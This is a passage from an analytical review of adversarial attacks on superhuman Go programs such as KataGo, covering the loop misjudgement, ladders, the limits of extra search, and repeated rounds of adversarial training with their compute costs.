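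The published game fits the theory less well. At move 189 the loop was still one stone short of closing, yet KataGo misjudged it. If the network passed its count only between touching stones, the count would have stopped at the gap. The network may treat two stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, as human players do, and pass its count across the gap. This is a natural extension of Wu's idea, but it is harder to test because testers would need to know which gaps the network ignores.

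### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked in the network's activations for the effect of a loop. Activations are the numbers the network computes in each layer for a particular position. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every point on the board.

The researchers built pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed loop and one without. To get from one to the other, they changed the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone by one point. They made one pair by hand, took another from a game between a human and KataGo, and based a third on a game by the adversary. The change hardly affected the score and did not alter the best moves or the status of any group. In the first two pairs, where the loop was dead, many versions of KataGo still gave very different estimates for the closed and open positions.

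At layer 25, the activations for the closed and open positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed in all three pairs, though less clearly in the third, where the loop was alive.

A fourth pair served as a control. Its loop was already open, and the researchers moved a stone without affecting the loop or the fight. The channels showed no unusual difference, so they do not react to just any change in the position.

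The researchers also compared nine versions of the network, the last two of which had been trained on loops. On a position with a closed loop, these two differed from the 2022 network much more than the other versions did. The latest version began to diverge after about layer 11, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, the training had changed the same channels that responded to opening the loop.

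This is good evidence that a closed loop changes the network's calculation in a specific way and that training on loops affects the same part of it. But it doesn't show that these channels cause the misjudgement. The most recent version diverged several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues think the channels may only be where the problem shows most strongly. One could test for a cause by copying the channels' numbers from the open position into the calculation for the closed one and seeing whether the estimate became correct, but the study compared activations without altering them.

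It also doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. A channel that held an inflated liberty count would differ between the two positions, but so would one that held the network's estimate of who is winning. The second possibility fits better, because the difference covered the whole board, including points far from the loop, and its sign depended on whose turn it was. The global pooling that Wu built into KataGo could spread such a difference across the board. A miscount in an earlier layer could therefore reach layer 26 only as a general change in the evaluation.

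Little later work has looked for the mechanism. In the discussion under the 2023 post, a researcher who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's network said she had not examined this attack, and that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

### Convolution, self-play or rare positions

In Wu's theory, the failure comes from a convolutional network combined with too few loops in its training. Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program that uses a transformer, a type of network in which every point on the board can use information directly from every other point. This program also lost to the cyclic attack, and they concluded that convolution is not the cause.

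The result shows that the failure does not require convolution. It is weaker evidence against the double-counting explanation, because a transformer might also learn a procedure that works on trees and fails on loops. Before the experiment, Wu had said he did not know what the result would be.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation for the failure, since neither copy of the program has a reason to attack loops that both rate as safe.

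*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on building a better network, compares two ten-block networks trained on a million games between strong human players on an online server. One was purely convolutional, and the other also had three transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the mixed network recognised loops more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. The estimated probability that the adversary's attack would succeed was also lower against the mixed network, at 23.91 per cent compared with 70.44 per cent.

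The convolutional network was highly vulnerable even though it had never played against itself, so a network can have this weakness without learning from self-play. But a small network trained on human games is also weaker in general, which may account for part of its error. The mixed network's better result suggests that design affects how serious the problem is, but that result comes from a small set of existing games, not from an adversary trained to find loops that the new network still misjudged.

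A shortage of examples could explain all these cases, since large loops are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu's early retraining results support this part of his theory. He started a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops, and within two months the network's estimates for many such positions had changed dramatically.

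## Ladders, rare openings and problems with one answer

KataGo's mistake with a loop is misjudging the group's current strength. Other positions are hard because the correct sequence is long. One side has to find the right move every time, and a single mistake, or one stone on the far side of the board, reverses the result. Some of these positions are easy for beginners, who know a rule that saves them the calculation. Others defeat professionals too, so a program's failure there is not a generalisation gap.

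### How a ladder works

Suppose White has a stone on D4, Black has stones on C4, C5 and D3, and it is Black's turn. Black plays E4, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, D5. White extends to D5 and now has two liberties, D6 and E5. Black plays D6, White E5, Black F5 and White E6, and the chase continues diagonally up the board. If the rest of the board is empty, it ends in the opposite corner, where Black captures 30 stones with the 59th move. This agrees with forum contributor xela's estimate of about 60 moves in *How LZ reads out ladders*.

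If White also has a stone on Q16, a common opening point, White's chain connects to it on reaching P16 and has three liberties, so Black can no longer put the chain in atari. Black is then in serious trouble, because the chasing stones are full of weaknesses. A white stone on F4, for example, puts both E4 and F5 in atari. Players call the stone on Q16 a ladder breaker. It was twelve lines away when the chase began, but without it Black would have captured 30 stones.

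A beginner can see this without calculating 59 moves. Each step repeats the last one, shifted diagonally, so the player only has to look along the diagonal for the first stone in the way. This rule settles the simple cases at any distance, though some ladder breakers are more complicated. Wang and colleagues note that a ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns.

### Why programs misread ladders

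A tree search has no such rule, and it spends some of its visits on other moves along the way. If the policy gives the correct move a probability of 95 per cent at each of the 59 steps, drawing moves from the policy would produce the whole ladder only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. A real search doesn't draw its moves this way, but the calculation shows how a small chance of error at each step compounds over a long sequence.

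The paper *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that the program learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. Its developers tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. According to an extract in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts per move generally helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. Ladder play also got worse for a while whenever the developers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

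Facebook AI (2019), which built the program, thought it probably learned ladders by brute force, needing more training for each extra length. A person who understands a short ladder also understands a long one, so this is a clear generalisation gap by the test of the weaker human. Wang and colleagues report that many other programs have the same difficulty, especially early in the game, and that it can persist with thousands of playouts per move.

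### What Leela Zero's network learned

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero's network evaluates ladders. Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero has no hand-made ladder input, so its network isn't given the answer. Du ran the network without search on 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder, with Black chasing, but one also had a white stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it.

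The network can therefore judge simple ladders without reading ahead. But Du used only two starting lengths, because the network did much worse on ladders that had just begun or had already run a long way. Du attributes the trouble with long ladders to their rarity in training. Strong players almost never play a ladder out, since both sides know how it will end.

Du then looked for the part of the network responsible by copying activations from the board with the breaker into the calculation for the board without it. Replacing a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers (only 1,805 numbers) moved the network's preference 79.9 per cent of the way to its value with the breaker. The next most influential channel moved it 15.7 per cent of the way. Du's experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than Wang and colleagues' study of loops, which only compared activations.

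Channel 118 seems to detect whether something lies along a certain diagonal, not whether there is a ladder, and later layers use this signal if there is one. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no ladder at all, the channel hardly changed, although the policy output did. The signal also forms about as early as it can, because information moves at most two points per layer and, in Du's example, needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the point where Black had to decide.

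The network's rule for reading ladders resembles the beginner's trick of looking along the diagonal, so "brute force" is too simple a description. But the beginner's trick works for ladders of any length and in any direction, while the network's rule works best at lengths that were common in its training. The network also appears to have learned a separate version of the rule for each of the four directions a ladder can run.

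### KataGo's ladder input

KataGo's developers avoided the problem with the hand-made ladder input mentioned earlier. In a ladder, each side has practically only one sensible move at every step, so an ordinary program can follow the sequence to its end and give the network the result. Wang and colleagues consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo.

Developers can write a routine for a weakness only if they know about it and the routine is simple enough. Ladders meet both conditions. KataGo's ladder routine also doesn't show that its network has learned to read ladders itself, because the network no longer needs to.

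The ELF measurements date from 2019, and Leela Zero's development stopped in 2021, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF's handling of ladders as an example of what can go wrong with AlphaZero-style learning.

### A board of disconnected columns

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which the winning rule is even simpler. Black has several columns of stones, with two empty points between neighbouring columns, and White has a large group on the right. Black moves first and wins by joining all the columns, because they then surround the white group and can capture it.

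Black needs only one point in each gap to join the columns on either side, while White needs both points to keep them apart. If White plays in a gap, Black takes the other point there. If White plays anywhere else, Black closes any gap that is still open. White therefore never gets both points in a gap. Mathematicians call this a pairing strategy. It always wins, and a beginner can play it without reading ahead once told how.

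When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. Wang and colleagues do not say which network or how many visits they used, although their paper dates from 2022 and 2023. Black might lose more often against an opponent who deliberately played into every gap, which the copy of KataGo playing White may not have done.

Their explanation is that Black has to follow the strategy flawlessly for a long time. They compare it to a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which a program has to walk along the edge of a cliff, where one wrong step undoes all the correct ones. If Black has to answer n times and each answer has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance of losing is

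1 − (1 − ε)^n

If a program must find 20 correct answers in a game and a single mistake loses it, an error rate of 2.5 per cent per answer is enough to lose about 40 per cent of games. The figure of 20 is invented, but the example shows that a program could get nearly every move right and still lose often.

Wang and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. If it is right, Black should lose less often with fewer gaps. At the same error rate, Black would lose about 12 per cent of games when five answers are needed. They describe only one board, so this remains untested. Length also doesn't explain why KataGo would miss any single answer, because the threat is only one move deep. The network may not recognise that the whole position depends on the gaps, and may play elsewhere because another move looks bigger. KataGo's estimates during the lost games could help separate the two explanations. If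 Black's estimated chance of winning stayed close to certainty until one slip, poor execution would be the likelier cause.

Either way, this is a generalisation gap that an opponent cannot use in practice, because no normal game leads to such a board and KataGo would have many earlier chances to avoid it.

### The Flying Dagger

Some rare openings also demand exact play over many moves, but no simple rule gives the answer. The best-known is the Flying Dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. This joseki, or established corner sequence, begins after one player invades at the point on the third line from both edges. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis*, suggests it may be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older joseki famous for their difficulty. He found that programs trained without special help had great difficulty with some of its tactics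 or missed them completely.

KataGo's developers at first gave users an option, described in the release notes for version 1.3.4, to avoid this joseki because the networks of the time might play it poorly. They later trained networks on the difficult variations. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, 5 to 10 per cent of these networks' training data used positions from human games and other outside sources.

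KataGo still played the games from those positions itself rather than copying anyone's moves. For some positions, the developers also supplied a "hint", a potentially good move that the search had to examine more deeply. Without the hint, the search might never have tried a move that the policy rated very low. The network learned to give the suggested move a higher probability if it turned out well, and bad hints did no lasting harm.

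The developers warned that the new networks might still misplay the opening and might be slightly weaker in games against earlier versions. They suspected that learning shapes rare in self-play had taken up some of the networks' capacity. Wang and colleagues later wrote that the added variations had solved the problem for KataGo, but that other programs still played some lines badly.

The Flying Dagger is hard for humans too, so these mistakes are not generalisation gaps.

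### Moves the network hardly considers

Collections of tesuji, or clever tactical moves, contain many positions in which the best move looks wrong. Lan and colleagues mention that Go researchers have used famous examples to find blind spots in programs. In some of these positions, the policy gives the best move a probability near zero.

Lan and colleagues do not count such failures as adversarial examples, because an amateur may find the program's losing move reasonable even after seeing the solution. They add that tesuji blind spots are rare and that there was no systematic way to find them.

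We therefore can't tell from a low policy probability whether a failure is a gap. In the example with two pointless stones, KataGo gave almost no probability to a move that an amateur could see was right, so that failure meets the test of the weaker human. KataGo gives equally little to many moves that strong amateurs would also overlook, and those failures don't meet it.

Some sharp lines are hard for both programs and human analysts to evaluate, even on small boards. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that in one fight, the evaluation can still be wrong after hundreds of thousands or even millions of playouts.

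### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

The most thoroughly studied case is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713. The problem covers the whole board, and the task is to find the best play for both sides, with Black to move. The main line contains very large exchanges of territory and a capturing race so close that one liberty can decide it. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an early choice can matter 100 moves later.

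The problem centres on a rare shape called a hanezeki, in which one player has a string of more than a dozen stones in atari. The opponent would normally capture the string, but doing so at the wrong moment loses the larger capturing race. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu calls a normally trained program "basically hopeless" here, because everything it has learned suggests that a large group in atari can simply be captured.

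In 2019, Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors, starting from a network about as strong as ELF OpenGo. About 70 per cent of the self-play games began from positions in the problem. One sixth of these games started from the initial position and the rest from later positions, mostly taken from human analysis. Wu gave the network no human evaluations or recommended moves.

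He also chose the starting positions so that every stage of the solution was about equally likely, since later positions vastly outnumber earlier ones. In each game he adjusted the komi, usually to within about a point of KataGo's current estimate of the fair value. A player who fell one or two points short of the best result would then often lose the game, so training rewarded precise play.

KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves in the human solutions. One of the strangest, known as the guzumi, appeared only in the last few days of training. KataGo also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two. The network still evaluated some lines incorrectly, and sometimes needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on a move.

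Amateurs continued the work. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, a contributor named Friday9i describes training KataGo for eleven months, mostly on two consumer graphics cards. Thomas Redecker, who had studied the problem for years, looked for positions that each new network misjudged, and Friday9i added them to the training. In February 2022 they announced a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by one point, or by two under a different assumption about how the starting position arose. The website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 reports that KataGo found this line in less than four months and did not change it during the other seven.

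That stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides in self-play may overlook the same refutation. A second network, which Redecker trained differently, provided a better check. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that it arrived at the same score. Games between the two networks could expose mistakes that one would have missed on its own. They also turned up unexpected lines that avoid the main capturing race and seem to lead to the same result.

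The agreement between the two networks makes the score fairly credible but does not prove it, because both are KataGo networks and may share a blind spot. The 2025 study of life-and-death solvers says that attempts to analyse the problem with programs of this kind have not produced definitive results.

Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2019) points out that a human who had never studied the problem would also play it very badly at first, as programs did before this training. The human solutions came from many person-years of study, so comparing them with what an ordinary network does in a few seconds would be unfair. Part of the difficulty reflects a real weakness in the programs, though, because they also misjudge large groups in much simpler capturing races.

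### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and a surprising move decided it. At move 78 Lee, playing White, wedged a stone into Black's position in the centre. DeepMind reported that the program had put the probability of this move at about one in ten thousand. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value output still gave AlphaGo about a 70 per cent chance of winning at that point, and the estimate dropped only around move 87.

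These figures show when AlphaGo's evaluation was wrong, but not why. Few professionals following the game had expected the move either, so an ordinary club player could not have corrected the program. A single game also can't show whether AlphaGo would have failed in similar positions. The loss is better evidence that the position was hard than that AlphaGo generalised poorly.

### Mirror Go

In mirror Go, one player copies every move at the opposite point of the board. The centre is the only point without an opposite. If White copies Black until only the centre is left and Black takes it, Black has 181 points and White has 180, plus a komi of 7.5, so White wins by 6.5. Black therefore has to break the symmetry, often through a fight near the centre, where a copied move can come one turn too late.

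Wang and colleagues note that programs don't usually train against mirror Go, in which White copies Black's moves. The strategy can win occasionally, but Black has most of the game to find a good move that also breaks the mirror. One such move at almost any time may be enough, whereas a ladder usually has only one right move at each step. A human who notices the copying can plan for it, so a program that plays on as usual does have a small weakness. Wang and colleagues give no win rate for the strategy and do not consider it a consistent weakness.

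## What more search repairs

A few dozen visits per move stop KataGo from passing too early, and the gift attack works less well as visits increase. But the attack on looped groups still wins most of its games when KataGo uses ten million visits. Much of this difference comes from how the search chooses which move to examine next.

### How long an unlikely move waits

At each position in its tree, KataGo's search uses the same formula as the adversary does on its own turns. It follows the move c with the highest value of

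V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value so far of move c for the player to move, and p(c) is its prior, the probability the policy gives it. N and n(c) are the numbers of visits to the position and to c, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for an untried move keeps growing with N, so with unlimited time the search would try every legal move.

An untried move has no average value yet. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo and Leela Zero give it the current position's average minus β · √P, where P is the total prior probability of the moves already tried and β is another constant. Once the tried moves cover most of the probability, this penalty is large and the search is less likely to try a new move.

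Suppose α is 1, β is 0.2, and the search has so far tried only one move, with a prior of 0.9. The move that would save the game then starts about 0.2 × √0.9 = 0.19 below this rival. If the saving move has a prior of 0.001, its bonus makes up the deficit when

0.001 × √(N − 1) = 0.19, which gives N = 190² + 1 = 36,101

The search therefore first tries the saving move after about 36,000 visits, or about 38,000 if the rival's own bonus is included.

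A prior ten times larger shortens the wait a hundredfold, to about 360 visits, and a prior ten times smaller lengthens it to 3.6 million. KataGo's wait is somewhat shorter in practice because, in the settings Tseng and colleagues list, α is 1.0 plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the visits.

### Why trying the move is not enough

KataGo normally plays the move with the most visits, so a single visit to the saving move won't get it played. That visit only replaces the move's starting value with the network's estimate of the position after it. If the network rates a doomed loop as safe, it will rate a move that defends the loop as a wasted turn. If it rates the position after the defence 0.19 below the rival move, the defence will have received only about 166 visits after a billion in total, compared with about 3,200 if the gap were 0.01.

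The search would switch moves sooner if the competing move's average value fell sharply. For that to happen, it has to find how the opponent captures the loop, but it predicts the opponent's moves with the same network. A policy output that treats the loop as safe may give little probability to moves that fill its liberties, so the search is slow to try those moves too. The value output may also keep predicting a win until just before the capture, so the search has to follow the line almost to its end.

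Two unlikely moves in a row are much harder to find than one. If both have a prior of 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the second gets its first visit only after the position before it has received about 36,000 visits. The first move might not receive that many even in a search of a billion visits.

Passing too early is easier to correct, since the search reaches the end of the game after only two moves.

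### Results up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues tested their finished adversary, which used 600 visits per move, against the ordinary 2022 network at four settings. The intervals for the two small samples are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% (69–91%) |
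| 10 million | 50 | 72% (58–84%) |

Search clearly helps, although 50 games are too few to show that ten million visits are better than one million. An appendix to the same paper gives the adversary's win rate at ten million visits as 76.7 per cent, with no explanation for the difference.

Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran this search in 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make a program weaker at the same number of visits. A slower search on one thread might have played better.

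The improvement is small compared with ordinary play, where going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo points, or roughly 148 per doubling. Against the adversary, the fall in its win rate from 97.3 to 72 per cent corresponds to about 460 points over more than eleven doublings, or 41 per doubling. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the gain in ordinary play continues at the same rate up to ten million visits.

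Tseng and colleagues made a similar comparison for later networks, including KataGo's from December 2023 and May 2024. They measured how much search each network needed to beat a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits, and how much it needed to beat the adversaries. Beating the strongest adversaries took more search than beating the copy.

Even the 2022 network's small improvement may come partly from the adversary's mistakes, because the adversary's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's search. The Go expert on Wang's team reviewed the nine games the adversary lost at one million visits. In five of them, the adversary had trapped a loop and was winning, but then let KataGo escape.

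The researchers returned to those five positions and had the adversary simulate KataGo's search too. It then found the winning move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in two positions, but the hardest needed 100,000. If the adversary had won these games, its score would have been 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent.

More search might also make KataGo less likely to build a loop. It would then lose fewer games without judging loops any better.

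### Positions with one last chance

To avoid these complications, the expert chose positions in which the loop was already on the board. They came from ten games that the 2022 network, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an older version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and the expert preferred ones where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. The team then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first.

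| Visits | Saving move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically by making a threat that the opponent must answer. The first row has no successes because the team chose only games that KataGo had lost at that setting. The rest of the table is good evidence that search can correct the judgement itself, since avoiding the loop was no longer part of KataGo's task. In one position, however, KataGo chose the saving move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive move at 100,000 and the saving move again at 250,000.

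The researchers also took five positions from random games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. They gave it a billion visits for each position, around a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five.

These positions were harder from the start, because a million visits had already failed to solve them. A billion visits might still solve some similar positions, since five failures in five attempts would not be surprising even if such a search solved a third of them. But Wang and colleagues are probably right that no practical amount of search could remove the 2022 network's weakness.

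### Traps set further ahead

Towards the end of its training, as its opponents searched more, the adversary also adapted by setting up captures that took longer to carry out.

To measure this, the expert compared 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 that the finished adversary won at ten million. For each game, the expert counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the loop until its capture. The expert assumed that the adversary captured as fast as possible, but included any delaying moves that KataGo actually played.

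The mean was 6.4 moves in the first group and 8.4 in the second. If the two groups had the same true mean, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the search has to consider three serious options at each move, two extra moves give it nine times as many lines to check.

Some of the difference may come from selection, because the comparison includes only games that the adversary won. If the program avoids the shallow traps when it searches with ten million visits, the adversary's remaining wins will involve deeper traps even if the adversary has not changed. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be substantial, since the adversary still won about three quarters of its games.

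Their own figures suggest that selection could explain more of the difference. Six of the 25 games in the first group had only three moves between the last chance and the capture. Without those six, the group's mean rises from 6.4 to 7.4, which closes half of the gap between the groups. Selection probably can't explain much more than that, because the adversary also loses games through its own mistakes. The expert's review of the adversary's training is also evidence of some real adaptation.

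### Is the loss beyond the horizon?

In computer chess, a horizon effect occurs when a program misses a loss just beyond its search depth. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested something similar after Tseng and colleagues published their newer attacks. He thought the attacks might push the collapse so far ahead that the network detected no problem, and that the network might rate the critical moves so low that the search would find the danger only after an enormous number of visits.

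The deeper traps fit the first part of his suggestion. So does an attack in which the victim fills its own last liberty to keep two parts of a loop connected, and the adversary captures the whole group on the next move. Against a network that Tseng's team had retrained over nine rounds, this attack won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. An error that loses the group immediately should take less search to correct.

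But depth doesn't explain every case. David Wu replied to Branwen that the gift attack involves no horizon effect, because the danger is only two or three moves away and both the policy and value outputs miss it.

The six shallow traps from the 1,600-visit games are further evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation. The capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, yet KataGo solved none of the six positions with 5,000 visits. It solved two at 50,000 visits, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. In the last position, it still chose the wrong move at a million visits but found the right one at 2.5 million. A search of 5,000 visits can easily look three moves ahead along the lines it favours, so it was probably favouring the wrong lines. This fits the second part of Branwen's suggestion better than the first.

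A horizon also can't explain why the network misjudges loops in particular. In Wu's edited positions, opening the loop was often enough to correct the error. If distance to the capture were the only problem, a long open chain of stones would be just as hard to judge. The search is needed because the network misjudges loops, and the length of the capture helps determine how much is needed.

In the five positions that KataGo didn't solve with a billion visits, the search may have neglected the right moves, or examined them many times and still misjudged the result. The published position tests don't separate these two kinds of failure, because they show which move KataGo ranked first but not how often it examined the saving move or how it rated the positions that followed.

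## What more training repairs

More search takes more time on every move, and it did not reliably correct the 2022 network's misjudgement of loops. A network that judged loops correctly would make that extra search unnecessary. KataGo's developers tried to teach the network to judge loops by starting some self-play games from positions that contained them. Outside researchers trained it against a series of adversaries, and also built a Go program with a different kind of network.

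A repair has to work against both the old adversary and a new one trained against the repaired network. The new adversary is the more important test, because anyone can download KataGo, freeze a copy and train an adversary against it. In all the tests below, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

### Starting games from loops

From December 2022, David Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. The two copies of the network played on as usual, so either could now lose by misjudging a loop. Wu added other arrangements of loops that online players found, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

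This worked against the old adversary, although the adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. Tseng and colleagues report that the December 2023 network never lost to it.

New adversaries did much better. Wang and colleagues continued training the old adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on loop positions for five months, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng's team then trained that adversary further against newer KataGo networks as they appeared between August and December 2023. It then won 65 per cent of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had stopped other versions of the attack from working, so the adversary had to specialise.

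In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary and from the gift attack. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng's team went back to the adversary from May 2023 and trained it against the new network. It learned to build larger, oblong loops and won more than half of its games even at 65,536 visits.

| KataGo network | Training on loops | New adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | New adversary's wins, 65,536 visits |
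|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | not reported |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The rise after May 2023 does not show that KataGo became worse at judging loops, because each figure depends on how good an attack the adversary found, and KataGo's network design also changed in 2023. But the table shows that after more than a year of training on loops, the May 2024 network was still vulnerable to an attack that took little compute, even when KataGo searched enough to play far above human strength.

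People can use these attacks too. *Positional adversarial training* describes how Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tried to copy the December 2023 adversary's plan by hand. More than twenty attempts failed, often because KataGo responded to the danger in time. In May 2024 he beat the December network at 512 visits by distracting it with a second threat. His move threatened to cut off the loop's tail while also filling one of the loop's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail and lost a lot, but was still ahead. It then had one more chance to save the loop by capturing part of the group inside, but played elsewhere.

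The attack with larger loops was easier for him to learn. In July 2024 he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair, starting with the 2022 network and the adversary that had beaten it. In each round they trained the network until its results against the current adversary stopped improving. They then froze the network and trained the adversary until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or reached its compute limit.

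During training, 18 per cent of the network's games were against the frozen adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. No one had to choose or write positions by hand, but the network needed more games to learn the same thing, because each game had to be played from the start to reach the loop.

After nine rounds, the network had a good defence against the adversaries it had faced. With 256 visits, each version quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data still included games from every round. But it rarely won every game, even though its opponents were very weak at ordinary Go. With only 4 visits, it remained vulnerable.

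The adversaries kept finding new loops, varying the size and position of the loop and especially the group inside it. The ninth adversary, which kept that group very small, won 59 per cent of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

The ninth adversary could beat the networks that some earlier adversaries had trained against with poor results. The researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had done poorly because they became stuck during training, rather than because the defence had improved.

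The repeated training also seems to have weakened the network in normal play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final version, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

### An attacker from outside the series

The ninth adversary came from the same line of adversaries that the network had trained against. To test the network against an unfamiliar one, the researchers trained another adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to attack loops. This new adversary never played the networks from the intermediate rounds, but it still learned a loop attack.

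According to *Iterated adversarial training*, this adversary gets the network to build bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent takes one of the points, the owner connects the stones by taking the other. Strong players use the shape all the time, but here it becomes part of the large loop whose last liberty the network itself fills. Tseng and colleagues point out that a human could play almost anywhere else, for example by capturing one of the many stones the adversary leaves in atari.

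This attack's win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096. Another adversary, whose training started from the finished original adversary, won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but also failed at high visit counts. Both stopped improving, whereas the original adversary had progressed quickly from beating the 2022 network at low visit counts to beating it at high ones.

The nine rounds therefore gave the network some protection against adversaries it had not trained against. A new attacker could still beat it at a superhuman setting after relatively little training, but won less often as the network searched more. The ninth adversary, which was trained for much longer, kept winning even as the search grew.

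### Replacing the convolutional network

To test whether convolution causes the mistake, Tseng and colleagues built their Go program around a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. The 16-layer network started from random weights. The researchers followed KataGo's training method closely but used only games the transformer played against itself, so it could not have picked up a shared weakness from other players' games. Earlier Go transformers could have, because they learned from games played by people or convolutional programs.

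Training the transformer took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 21,681 days for the 2022 KataGo network. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computing power per move. The researchers estimate that it needed 32,768 visits per move to play at the level of top human players. They based this estimate on games against KataGo, results on the KGS server and three games against professionals, of which the program won two.

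The project page *Vision transformer* puts the program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, while *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) says it was trained to superhuman levels. The main test used twice as many visits (65,536), so the program was probably at or a little above the top human level in that test.

The original adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5 per cent of its games against one that used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. It favoured crowded boards and small groups inside the loop. The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11.

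This rules out convolution as a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but they say the cause may also be a more general limit of deep learning, and that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid the problem. The experiment changed the network but kept the training method, so it could not test whether the training method is the cause.

The mixed network of Ju and colleagues lost to the old adversary much less often than their convolutional network did. Its design also seems to help in ordinary play. It won 60.9 per cent of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 per cent for the convolutional network.

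The test against the old adversary consisted of 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a loop. KataGo's December 2023 network did even better against that adversary, but a retrained adversary usually beat the network at 4,096 visits. A low loss rate against an old attack is therefore weak evidence of a repair.

### What attacks and defences cost

Tseng and colleagues estimate the compute used to train each network, measured in days on one V100 GPU. The table gives the total for each victim and adversary, including the earlier versions they were trained from. The last column excludes the compute used to train the network the adversary started from.

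| Victim | Victim's total | Adversary's total | Adversary's share | New training for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 2,223 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13% | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Network after nine rounds, ninth adversary | 28,296 | 7,337 | 26% | not given separately |
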